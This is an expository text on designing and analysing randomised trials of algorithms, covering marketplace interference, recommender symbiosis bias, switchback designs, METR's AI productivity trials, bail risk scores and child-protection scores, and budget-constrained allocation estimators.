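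In a market, participants can affect one another without ever meeting. Suppose a rental website gives half its hosts an algorithm that recommends lower prices. Their bookings rise, partly because guests switch from hosts in the control arm, whose bookings fall. The difference between the arms counts those guests twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. If every host had the algorithm, there would be no control hosts to take guests from. (A service with a fixed number of places creates a similar dependence between the people who apply for them.)

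Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describe this with a simple model:

Y = α + βZ + γs

Suppose Y = α + βZ + γs, where Y is a seller's expected bookings, Z is 1 if the seller gets the treatment and 0 if not, and s is the share of the seller's competitors who get it. Treating everyone instead of no one changes both Z and s from 0 to 1, so the full effect is β + γ. But if researchers randomise individual sellers, about half of each seller's competitors get the treatment whichever arm the seller is in. The γ term then cancels out when researchers compare the arms, and the trial estimates only β. Among competitors, β and γ usually have opposite signs, so the estimate is too large. When people copy one another, as they might after a vaccination campaign, the signs match and the estimate is too small.

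The researchers measured the bias by comparing two trial designs at Airbnb, the accommodation website, over six days in March 2019. They used guests' browsing records to group 2.6 million listings into clusters of up to 1,000 listings that were likely to compete with one another. They then randomly chose 25% of the clusters for a trial that assigned individual listings, and put the other 75% into a trial that assigned whole clusters. In both trials, guests paid higher fees for listings in the treatment arm than in the control arm.

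Randomising listings gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, and randomising clusters gave 0.277. Interference therefore accounted for 19.76% of the first estimate. The true share is probably higher, because guests also compare listings from different clusters. The researchers think the interference came from guests comparing listings rather than from hosts copying one another. In the month before the trial, only 21.3% of hosts had looked at a competitor's page in their own area.

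The treatment in that trial was a fee. An earlier paper by the same team, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), reports a similar experiment on a new version of the software that suggests prices to hosts. Interference made up an estimated 54% of the effect found by randomising listings, but this result was not statistically significant. Hosts could ignore the suggestions, which diluted the effect and left the trial with too little power to detect anything but extreme bias. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) cites an analysis of an email campaign on eBay that found a similarly large bias, with the simple estimate about twice the true effect.

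The success of cluster randomisation depends on how closely the clusters match the real pattern of competition. Holtz and colleagues prove that in their model it never increases the bias, but the proof covers only treatments that push every treated seller's demand in the same direction. It doesn't cover a pricing algorithm that recommends higher prices to some hosts and lower prices to others. Cluster trials also have less statistical power than trials that randomise individuals.

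An alternative is to randomise both buyers and sellers and apply the treatment only when both parties to a transaction are in the treatment arm. This design doesn't work for a tool that helps sellers set prices, because a seller must have the tool for all transactions or none.

### When both arms train the same system

Tests of recommendation systems can also be biased even if users never influence one another. During a test, platforms often retrain both versions of a recommender on the pooled records of all users, so each version learns from what the other showed people. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

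An invented example shows how it can reverse a result. A platform has an old video that 10% of viewers click on and a new one that 20% would click on. A "greedy" algorithm always shows the video with the best record so far. By bad luck, the first few viewers of the new video don't click, so the greedy algorithm never shows it again. An "exploring" algorithm picks a video at random for 10% of users, so it eventually finds that the new one is better. It then shows the new video 95% of the time.

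| Algorithm | Click rate when it runs alone | Click rate in a test with pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | 20% |
| Exploring | 19.5% | 19.5% |

In the test, the greedy algorithm learns about the new video from the exploring algorithm's data in the other arm, so it loses no clicks to experimenting. The platform then adopts the greedy algorithm, and click rates fall once no exploring algorithm is left to supply that data.

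Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove versions of this result for several standard algorithms. Pooled data can make the worse algorithm look better than its rival if it is worse because it explores too little, but the test still picks the right winner if it is worse because it explores too much. They propose checking the result by moving users to the apparent winner in stages, as companies already do when they introduce changes. If the average outcome across all users gets worse as the apparent winner's share grows, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

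Evidence also comes from a real platform. Brennan and colleagues analysed a test on a large recommender in which people in randomly chosen countries saw more recently published content. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. We would expect this pattern if data from treated countries had changed the recommendations elsewhere. But it is a correlation across countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not rigorously establish the cause.

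Each version can be trained only on data from its own arm, but recommenders perform worse with less data, and performance may drop more for one version than the other, especially if its arm is smaller. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, separating the data reduced the original bias but sometimes introduced a new one in the opposite direction. Randomising clusters of similar users reduced the original bias by less and gave wider confidence intervals, but did not introduce the new bias.

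*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the problem in live advertising, where software chooses an advert and bids for the space to show it. The researchers first gave one model all the traffic for two days, so it trained only on its own data. They then collected mixed data for two more days and compared this reference model with models trained in other ways. Clicks cost 19.58 units of local currency with the reference model and 9.73 with a model trained on pooled data. A company that relied on the pooled model would have underestimated the cost of clicks by about half.

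However, a model trained only on its own share of the mixed data had almost the same cost, 10.74, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation. Chance or the smaller amount of data may have contributed. The comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the 95% confidence intervals for the reference model (13.33 to 32.16) and the pooled model (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

### Switching the whole system on and off

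A switchback trial randomises periods of time. A taxi platform might use a new dispatch rule for the whole city in some hours and the old rule in others, so that riders under one rule never compete for drivers with riders under the other. The main danger is carryover, when one period affects the next.

Hu and Wager give the example of a rule that sends the nearest driver to each passenger and a more careful rule that keeps drivers near places where demand will soon rise. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver rule starts with drivers well placed by the careful rule, while the careful rule starts with badly placed drivers. The trial therefore underestimates the benefit of the careful rule.

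Suppose passengers wait five minutes on average under either rule for the first 20 minutes after a switch. After that, they wait six minutes on average under the nearest-driver rule and four under the careful rule. With one-hour periods, the averages are 5.67 and 4.33 minutes, so the estimated benefit is 1.33 minutes instead of two. With 20-minute periods, it would be zero. If the analyst discards the first 20 minutes after each switch, the one-hour design gives the correct answer, but a third of the data is lost.

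Longer periods reduce carryover, but the trial then has fewer periods, and an event such as a storm or a football match can fall mostly in one arm. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off as central to the design. Hu and Wager show that, in the long run, the error in a standard switchback shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. Discarding data after each switch reduces the required length to a little over four times the original, close to what would be possible without carryover.

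These results assume that the effects of a switch fade quickly. That is plausible for taxis' positions, but not for users' habits or for a recommender that keeps what it has learned. Airbnb's guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking, so a booking made under one algorithm may be due to the other. A switchback also estimates the effect only under the conditions at the time, so results from December may not hold in July.

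### People who do not stay in their arm

All these designs require researchers to control who uses the software. Researchers often lack that control with general-purpose AI, because people in the control arm can open a chatbot on their own phones. An intention-to-treat analysis then compares more AI use with less, rather than AI with no AI.

If researchers know how many people used AI in each arm, they can estimate the effect of using it:

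effect of use = intention-to-treat effect / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on a task, and people use it for 80% of tasks in the AI arm and 30% in the control arm. The average time per task then differs by 10 minutes between the arms, and dividing this by the difference in AI use, 0.5, gives the 20 minutes saved. This works if assignment affects the time taken only by changing whether people use AI, and if being assigned to the AI arm never leads anyone to avoid AI they would otherwise have used. The estimate applies only to tasks where assignment changed whether people used AI. As use in the control arm approaches use in the AI arm, the divisor approaches zero and the estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful.

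Two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how quickly this can become a problem. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. Assigning programmers instead of tasks would have left about eight people in each arm.

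Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. The researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, and programmers chose not to use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. The researchers adjusted the 19% estimate for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. Without the adjustment, the estimate would have been 34%, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI arm.

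METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the newcomers (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data only very weak evidence about how much the benefit had grown.

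The main reason is that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

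If participants hold some tasks back before randomisation, the two arms remain comparable, but the result applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time needed by 10% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 26%, but if the programmer submits only the first six, even a perfect trial will measure a saving of 10%.

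Dropping tasks after the coin flip is worse, because the arms may no longer be comparable. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the control arm would look faster than it should, and the benefit of AI would look smaller. Time had also become harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible given which programmers and tasks were missing, but the trial cannot show how much larger.

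The alternatives all have drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while, but researchers would learn less about long-term use. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, so that participants could not withhold tasks. Becker and colleagues avoided this because set tasks can be unrealistic. They cite an earlier trial that found a 56% speed-up on building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much of the AI's training data.

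METR also considered randomly assigning programmers rather than tasks. A programmer would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join if they risked losing AI for all their work, and the trial would have less statistical power. If hardly anyone will work without AI, researchers can still compare a new tool with the tools people already use. That would help an employer choose between the tools, but it would not show how much AI helps overall.

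## How can a trial show whether an algorithm's advice improves human decisions?

METR could time a programming task whether or not the programmer used AI, but an official's decision about a person often limits what anyone can find out afterwards. If a judge detains someone until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers can count the released people who fail to return, but not the people detained needlessly. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

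Suppose two judges each see 100 people under arrest, and in each group 30 would miss court if released. The first judge releases 80 people, of whom 16 miss court (20%). The second releases 40, of whom four miss court (10%). The second judge has a lower rate of missed court dates but makes more mistakes overall, because detaining someone who would have attended court is also a mistake. Of the 60 people the second judge detains, 26 would have missed court and 34 would have attended. The first judge detains only 20 people, of whom six would have attended. Counting both kinds of mistake, the first judge makes 22 and the second makes 38. With real cases, nobody would know how many people in each group would miss court if released, so nobody could count the mistaken detentions.

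### The bail trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in judges' decisions. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors from a person's criminal history and age to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation of either a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing, or cash bail, where the person must deposit money to go free.

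In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. If it was odd, the judge received none of this, although staff still calculated the PSA. Prosecutors could not choose which arm a case entered, because only the clerk knew which number came next. One judge made the decisions. The participants were the people under arrest, and the analysis covers only the first hearings of 1,891 of them, 948 with the advice and 943 without.

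The judge chose a signature bond 705 times in each arm, so the advice hardly changed how often people got cash bail (25.6% with it and 25.2% without). The advice did change who got cash bail. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the advice and 69.9% without it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how the defendants would have behaved under each possible decision.

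### Effects on different types of people

Imai and colleagues divide people into three types, according to how they would behave under each decision.

| Type | On a signature bond | With cash bail | What good advice would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | Offends | Does not offend | Make cash bail more likely |
| Risky | Offends | Offends | Little, since bail does not prevent the offence |
| Safe | Does not offend | Does not offend | Make cash bail less likely |

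("Offends" can also stand for missing court.) The estimand is the effect of the advice on the decision within each type:

effect for a type = share given cash bail with advice − share given cash bail without advice

Suppose each arm has 20 preventable, 10 risky and 70 safe people. Without advice, the judge sets cash bail for eight preventable, three risky and 14 safe people, 25 in all. With advice, the judge sets it for 14 preventable, three risky and eight safe people, again 25. The advice has no overall effect on the number of people given cash bail, but it prevents six offences and spares six safe people a needless payment.

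Nobody can see a person's type, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues estimate the effects by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. This is doubtful because the judge had information the researchers lacked, including a police account of the incident and sometimes details about the person's job and family. The researchers therefore checked how much their results would change if the assumption failed. The three types also leave out people who would offend only if they got cash bail, perhaps because they lost their job while in jail.

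They found little overall effect on decisions or behaviour. The advice may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the PSA rated as risky. The share of women given cash bail was 20.9% without the advice and 16.2% with it, while the share of men was 26.4% without it and 28.2% with it. However, only 400 participants were women, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the change among them runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of three.

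### Comparing error rates that nobody can measure

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) avoid the doubtful assumption by considering only how a person would behave on a signature bond. The judge makes a false negative error by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, and a false positive error by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond.

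The table uses the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes. Each figure is a percentage of all cases in that arm.

| Decision and outcome | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 22.38 | 21.31 | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.39 | 53.06 | +0.67 |
| Cash bail (correct or false positive, unknown) | 25.24 | 25.63 | +0.39 |

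The judge's error rate without the advice could be anything from 22%, if all the cash bail was warranted, to 48%, if none of it was. But researchers can still estimate the difference between the arms. Let q be the percentage of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Because the assignment was random, q is the same in both arms, apart from chance. Everyone in this group got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive. False positives therefore make up q − 52.39 without the advice and q − 53.06 with it. The difference is −0.67 whatever the value of q:

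change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Adding the change in false negatives gives an estimated 1.74 percentage points fewer errors with the advice, but a simple 95% interval based on these counts runs from nine points fewer to over five points more.

A county may consider one error worse than the other. It can then multiply false positives by a weight, such as 0.5 if it considers needless bail half as bad as a crime that bail might have prevented. The method estimates the difference in the weighted total of errors, and researchers can report which weights would favour the advice.

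The method requires random assignment, with every case having some chance of being placed in each arm. It also relies on two assumptions about behaviour, one of which is that the advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. This assumption fails if a judge learns from the printouts and decides other cases differently as a result.

The other assumption is that the advice affects a person's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This would fail if the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result. It could also fail less visibly, because the judge can order monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders, which both analyses leave out. If the advice led the judge to monitor more people on signature bonds, and monitoring prevented crimes, the calculation would wrongly attribute that effect to better choices about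 bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for the characteristics of each case. The advice made no significant difference to errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The results were similar when they looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it did not. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the interval above seems wide enough to include a useful improvement or a comparable harm.

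The method also has a drawback, because it counts cash bail for a "risky" person as correct even if bail does not stop that person from offending. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on behaviour under both options, and that studying both would again require stronger assumptions.

### How the algorithm would have done alone

Staff calculated the PSA's recommendation for every defendant in the trial, so researchers can compare it with the judge's decisions in the arm without advice, even though the PSA alone never set anyone's bail.

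| Judge, without advice | PSA | Cases | What the case adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Nothing, since both are right or both are wrong |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | The person's behaviour shows which was right |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | One was right, but nobody knows which |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Nothing, since both are right or both are wrong |

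Suppose 75 of the 195 people in the second row went on to commit a crime. The PSA would have been right about those 75 and wrong about the other 120, which is 45 more errors than the judge made. The 89 unknown cases could shift that difference by up to 89 in either direction. The PSA could therefore have made anywhere from 44 fewer errors than the judge to 134 more, so researchers could not tell which was better.

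The range can still be informative when the outcome is rare. If only 15 of the 195 committed a violent crime, the PSA would have made 165 more errors than the judge in that row. Even if it was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would have made at least 76 more errors than the judge overall.

The arm with advice helps to narrow this range. The judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 7.4% of cases in that arm, compared with 9.4% in the arm without advice, so fewer of the relevant outcomes are missing. Because both arms are random samples of the same population, researchers can use the more complete one to limit what is possible in the other.

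Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and significantly more errors overall when they counted only violent crime. This is partly because the PSA recommended cash bail more often. In cases without advice, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge set it 25% of the time. Only about 6% of people committed a new violent crime, so almost any system that recommends more cash bail will do badly on this measure. The PSA's recommendation is also based on the risk of missed court dates and other crimes, but recommending cash bail on those grounds still counts as an error here if the person commits no new violent crime.

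The same calculation works for any algorithm that researchers can run on the case records, even if the judge never saw its output. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test a large language model available in 2024, which also did worse than the judge. That result does not apply to current models.

All these results are interim, covering the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county, and the full trial is better evidence than the interim data wherever they differ. The county had already announced, in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. At that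 point the researchers still had up to two years of outcomes to collect.

### Advice to child protection workers

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied an algorithm's advice in a setting where they could observe an outcome for everyone. When someone in the Colorado county they studied reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of about six social workers usually decides whether to send an investigator. Teams investigate about 30% of reports. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years, mainly using the household's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation or recommend a decision.

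The trial randomised households. The researchers planned to assign each mother at random and give her children the same assignment, which they would keep if someone reported the family again. The trial included 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. About 170 workers handled cases in both arms, and they saw no score for control families. Workers could ignore the scores, but teams wrote them down in 73% of decisions where they were available. Use was probably higher, since some teams may have looked at the scores without noting them.

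Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not an investigator visited. Comparing the two arms therefore shows whether access to the advice left children better or worse off on average, but not whether any particular decision was correct.

In the February 2026 version, children in the algorithm arm had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or 0.034 fewer visits per child. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.065 to 0.003 fewer visits per child (p = 0.068). The 95% interval includes zero, running from about 44% fewer visits to 2% more.

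An index of six kinds of visit that can point to maltreatment fell by 0.050 standard deviations (90% interval 0.009 to 0.091, p = 0.046). The preregistered plan did not specify how to combine the six kinds, so the researchers tried several ways, most of which gave similar results. But when they recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the fall was smaller and inconclusive (0.038, standard error 0.032). Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from a few children who would otherwise have had many visits.

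Mistakes in the randomisation add some uncertainty. The software overwrote some early assignments, so the researchers excluded 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 assigned siblings separately if the records named no mother, and moved all of them to the algorithm arm if any one of them was in it, so a group of three such siblings had only a one-in-eight chance of being in the control arm. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, which deals with this problem. Another 80 children had switched from the control arm to the algorithm arm. Under the least favourable assumption about children who switched, the estimated reduction in injury visits is 0.029 per child (p = 0.125).

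### Why the estimate fell from 29% to 21%

In the January 2025 version of the paper, the reduction in injury visits was 29%. The most important difference is that the earlier figure covers the 3,431 children whose families entered during the first year, while the later one covers all 4,681.

The researchers had a good reason to leave out the later entrants. The hospital records in that version stopped in June 2022, so children who entered late had little time to show any benefit. Workers could also see scores for both arms after the trial ended in March. But the preregistered plan did not include this restriction, so the full sample is the safer choice for the main result, though it probably understates the effect of lasting access to the algorithm.

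The late entrants' short follow-up does not fully explain the change. The first-year estimate was 0.060 fewer visits per child. If the 1,250 late entrants had shown no effect, the estimate for everyone would have been about 0.044, not 0.034. Either injuries were slightly more common with the algorithm among the late entrants, which could easily be chance, or the researchers also revised the data. The average number of hospital visits among the same 4,681 children is 1.64 in one version and 1.68 in the other, so they did revise some of the data.

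### How the advice may have helped, and whom

Workers with access to the algorithm seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. The children they did not investigate later had less harm on the hospital index than uninvestigated children in the control arm, by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.125 less to 0.005 more). Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the algorithm arm, compared with 6% in the control arm.

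Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long family history, which left workers more time to think about the new allegation. Teams with the algorithm were somewhat more likely to mention siblings, custody, and whether events were recent in their notes. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty. This account is plausible but not proven, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, would have prompted the same discussion.

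The 2025 abstract described the benefits as especially large for disadvantaged groups. In the later results, the estimated benefits are also larger for these groups, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. In the table, a negative figure means the harm index fell more in that group than among other children.

| Group | Children | Additional change in harm index | 95% interval |
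|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | −0.23 | −0.97 to 0.51 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | −0.15 | −0.37 to 0.07 |
| Girls | 2,452 | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.01 |
| Children in families on food stamps | 2,977 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |

The evidence that the algorithm changed which Black children workers investigated is somewhat stronger. Among control-group children with below-median scores, the investigation rate was 43 percentage points higher for Black children than for others. Access to the algorithm reduced this gap by 40 points, with a 95% interval from five to 75. However, the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the median, gave no significant result. It estimated that the gap fell by 13 points, with an interval from a fall of 34 to a rise of eight.

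### Workers with the algorithm, or the algorithm alone?

The law did not allow an arm in which the algorithm decided alone. Some allegations must be investigated whatever the score, and a high score alone does not justify an investigation. Grimon and Mills instead applied a hypothetical rule to the control arm, under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated.

When the workers and the rule agreed, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When the workers investigated but the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have done no worse without the investigation. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation. Each time, they applied the same benefit to every child, except that harm could not fall below zero visits.

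These assumptions strongly favour the algorithm, because an investigation can help the children whom the rule picks, while children whom only the workers picked lose nothing by going without one. Even so, average harm was lower when workers had the algorithm than under the rule, unless an investigation reduced harm by about one standard deviation or more, which would be a very large benefit. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that workers with the algorithm protect children better than the algorithm would alone.

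Comparing who would be investigated requires fewer assumptions, because it does not involve outcomes. Following the rule would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the algorithm. The gaps between these groups and other children were smaller in the trial's algorithm arm than under the rule, although some estimates are imprecise.

### Why the two trials need not conflict

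The bail trial found no clear improvement and the child protection trial found a probable one, but their main results measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed whether the judge's decisions matched how people would behave on a signature bond, while Grimon and Mills estimated how often children went to hospital.

In the bail trial, new crimes followed 27.3% of cases with the advice and 28.0% without it. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 17% fewer people committing a new crime with the advice to 12% more. For children's injury visits, the interval runs from 44% fewer to 2% more. The two kinds of harm are too different to pool the results, but both trials are compatible with a modest benefit, such as a 10% reduction in harm.

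The true effects may also differ, because the advice informed very different kinds of decision. The judge worked alone and received a recommendation based on a short list of facts. The social workers met as a group to discuss each family, and the algorithm condensed a long history that they would otherwise have had to search. An investigation can also lead to services that protect a child, whereas moving cash bail from one person to another reduces crime only if bail would have stopped the second person from offending.

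How often people follow an algorithm's advice does not show whether the advice helps. In Dane County, the judge's decisions moved closer to the PSA's recommendations without becoming measurably more accurate. In Colorado, workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores, yet children seem to have fared better. If researchers had measured only how often people followed the algorithm, they would have wrongly ranked the PSA above the Colorado tool.

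Two trials that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the features, for example by giving some social work teams a score and others a recommendation based on the same data.

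## How do you test an algorithm that decides who gets a scarce service?

A clinic with staff time for 50 reminder calls cannot call all 500 of its patients, whereas a judge can give every defendant a signature bond. An algorithm that chooses the 50 patients helps some only by passing over others. A trial of such an algorithm has to account for both the people the algorithm picks and those it leaves out.

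### How a fixed budget links people together

Suppose a clinic has time to call two patients, and an algorithm gives four patients priority scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60. The clinic would call the patients who scored 90 and 80. If a fifth patient then registers with a score of 85, the patient who scored 80 loses the call, although nothing about that patient has changed. If the clinic instead called everyone who scored above 75, with no limit on the number of calls, both patients would get a call.

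The usual formulas for standard errors assume that one participant's result does not depend on who else is in the arm. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out that a budget breaks this assumption. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* that each arm gives only one independent observation of an allocation policy, no matter how many people are in the arm, because the policy divides the budget among the whole group at once.

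This matters less in large arms, because a few newcomers barely move the cut-off. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the estimates still follow a bell curve when the arms are large. They also simulated 1,000 trials in each of three settings, with 5,000 people per arm, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 95.6% of the time.

Noise is a bigger problem. If only 500 of 10,000 people can get the service, at least 9,000 will go without it under both of the policies being compared. Their outcomes still vary by chance, and this variation can hide the effect on the few people who would get the service under one policy but not the other.

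### Comparing whole arms, or only the people selected

Suppose a trial has 10,000 people in each arm, each with a 30% chance of success, such as keeping an appointment. In the policy arm, an algorithm selects 500 people for a service that raises their chance to 40%. Nobody in the control arm gets the service.

The base estimator compares the two whole arms and converts the difference into an effect per service:

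base estimate = (mean outcome in policy arm − mean outcome in control arm) × (people per arm / services)

The subgroup estimator leaves out everyone the policy would not select:

subgroup estimate = mean outcome of people selected in policy arm − mean outcome of people the policy would have selected in control arm

Both estimate the same quantity, the average effect of the service on the people whom the policy selects, but they differ greatly in precision. In the table, the z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the z-score is about two or more.

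| Estimator | Success in policy arm | Success in control arm | Effect per service | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.5% of 10,000 | 30% of 10,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 0.8 |
| Subgroup | 40% of 500 | 30% of 500 | 10 points | 3 points | 3.3 |

The service produces 50 extra successes, but chance alone typically creates a gap of about 63 between the 9,500 unselected people in one arm and the 9,500 in the other. The base estimator includes that gap, which the subgroup estimator leaves out. Researchers would need about 19 times as many people and services to reach a z-score of 3.3 with the base estimator.

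To use the subgroup estimator, researchers run the algorithm on the control arm's records with the same budget and list the people it would have picked. They cannot simply compare people in the policy arm who got the service with those who did not, because the algorithm did not pick people at random, so the two groups might have fared differently even without the service.

In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, the subgroup estimator's confidence intervals were between a third and about two-fifths as wide as the base estimator's, and as little as an eighth as wide when services were very scarce. The subgroup estimator also works on a trial in which everyone in one arm got the service, so researchers can use one such trial to assess several policies or budgets. They should not test a policy on the same outcomes they used to design it, because the policy would look better than it is.

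The subgroup estimator is less precise if people near the cut-off have very unusual outcomes, because chance then determines how many of them end up on each list. In an example that Boehmer and colleagues constructed to show this, its intervals were about 20% wider than the base estimator's.

A more practical weakness is that the subgroup estimator assumes the policy has no effect on people it does not select. Suppose the staff who make the calls have less time for other patients' questions, and success among the other 9,500 falls from 30% to 29.5%. The loss of about 48 successes would cancel almost all of the 50 gained. The subgroup estimate would still be ten points. The base estimate would be close to zero on average, although a single trial would be too noisy to show the difference. Researchers who suspect such side effects should report both estimates.

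### Does the service work, and does the policy choose well?

A clear result from the subgroup estimator shows that the service helps the people the policy selects, but not that the policy selects better than a simpler rule would. For example, if a reminder call helps every patient equally, a lottery would do just as well as the algorithm.

Suppose the clinic's old rule also selected 500 people out of 10,000, and 300 of them are people the algorithm would select too.

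| Who selects them | People | Success without service | Success with service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 300 | 30% | 40% |
| Only the algorithm | 200 | 30% | 45% |
| Only the old rule | 200 | 30% | 35% |
| Neither | 9,300 | 30% | They never get it |

The algorithm produces 60 extra successes and the old rule 40, so switching to the algorithm adds 20. This is the 30 successes gained among people whom only the algorithm selects, minus the 10 lost among the people they displace.

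Suppose researchers run a trial with three arms of 10,000 people each: the algorithm, the old rule and no service. With the subgroup estimator, the expected z-score against no service is 4.0 for the algorithm and 2.7 for the old rule, so the trial would probably show that the service works under either policy. But comparing the whole algorithm arm with the whole old-rule arm gives an expected z-score of only 0.3.

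They can improve on this by applying both policies to everyone's records and comparing only the 400 people in each arm on whom the policies disagree. This raises the expected z-score to 1.5, which is still too low to be reliable. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that a service works but much too small to show that an algorithm allocates it better. Without an arm for the old rule, they could not compare the two policies directly.

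### Swapping people between arms

Mate and colleagues found another way to remove the noise caused by people whom both policies treat alike. Their method, assignment permutation, also works when a programme allocates services over many rounds.

Suppose two people are in different arms, neither got the service, and neither would have got it in the other arm. If the lottery had swapped them, the same people would have got the service and nobody's outcome would have changed. Researchers therefore know the result of that alternative trial without running it. The estimator averages the results of the actual trial and all the alternative trials they can work out this way.

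Researchers can swap two people between arms only if both received the same thing in every round and each would have received the same thing under the other arm's policy. For policies that rank people by score, researchers check the second condition by seeing whether each person's scores fall on the same side of the cut-off under both policies in every round. They don't swap anyone exactly at a cut-off, because moving that person could change who else gets the service.

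In this invented example, each arm has four people and the algorithm has one service to give.

| Arm | Score | Service | Success | Can researchers swap this person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 8 | Yes | Yes | No, the score is the cut-off |
| Algorithm | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Algorithm | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Algorithm | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control | 9 | No | No | No, the algorithm would select this person |
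| Control | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

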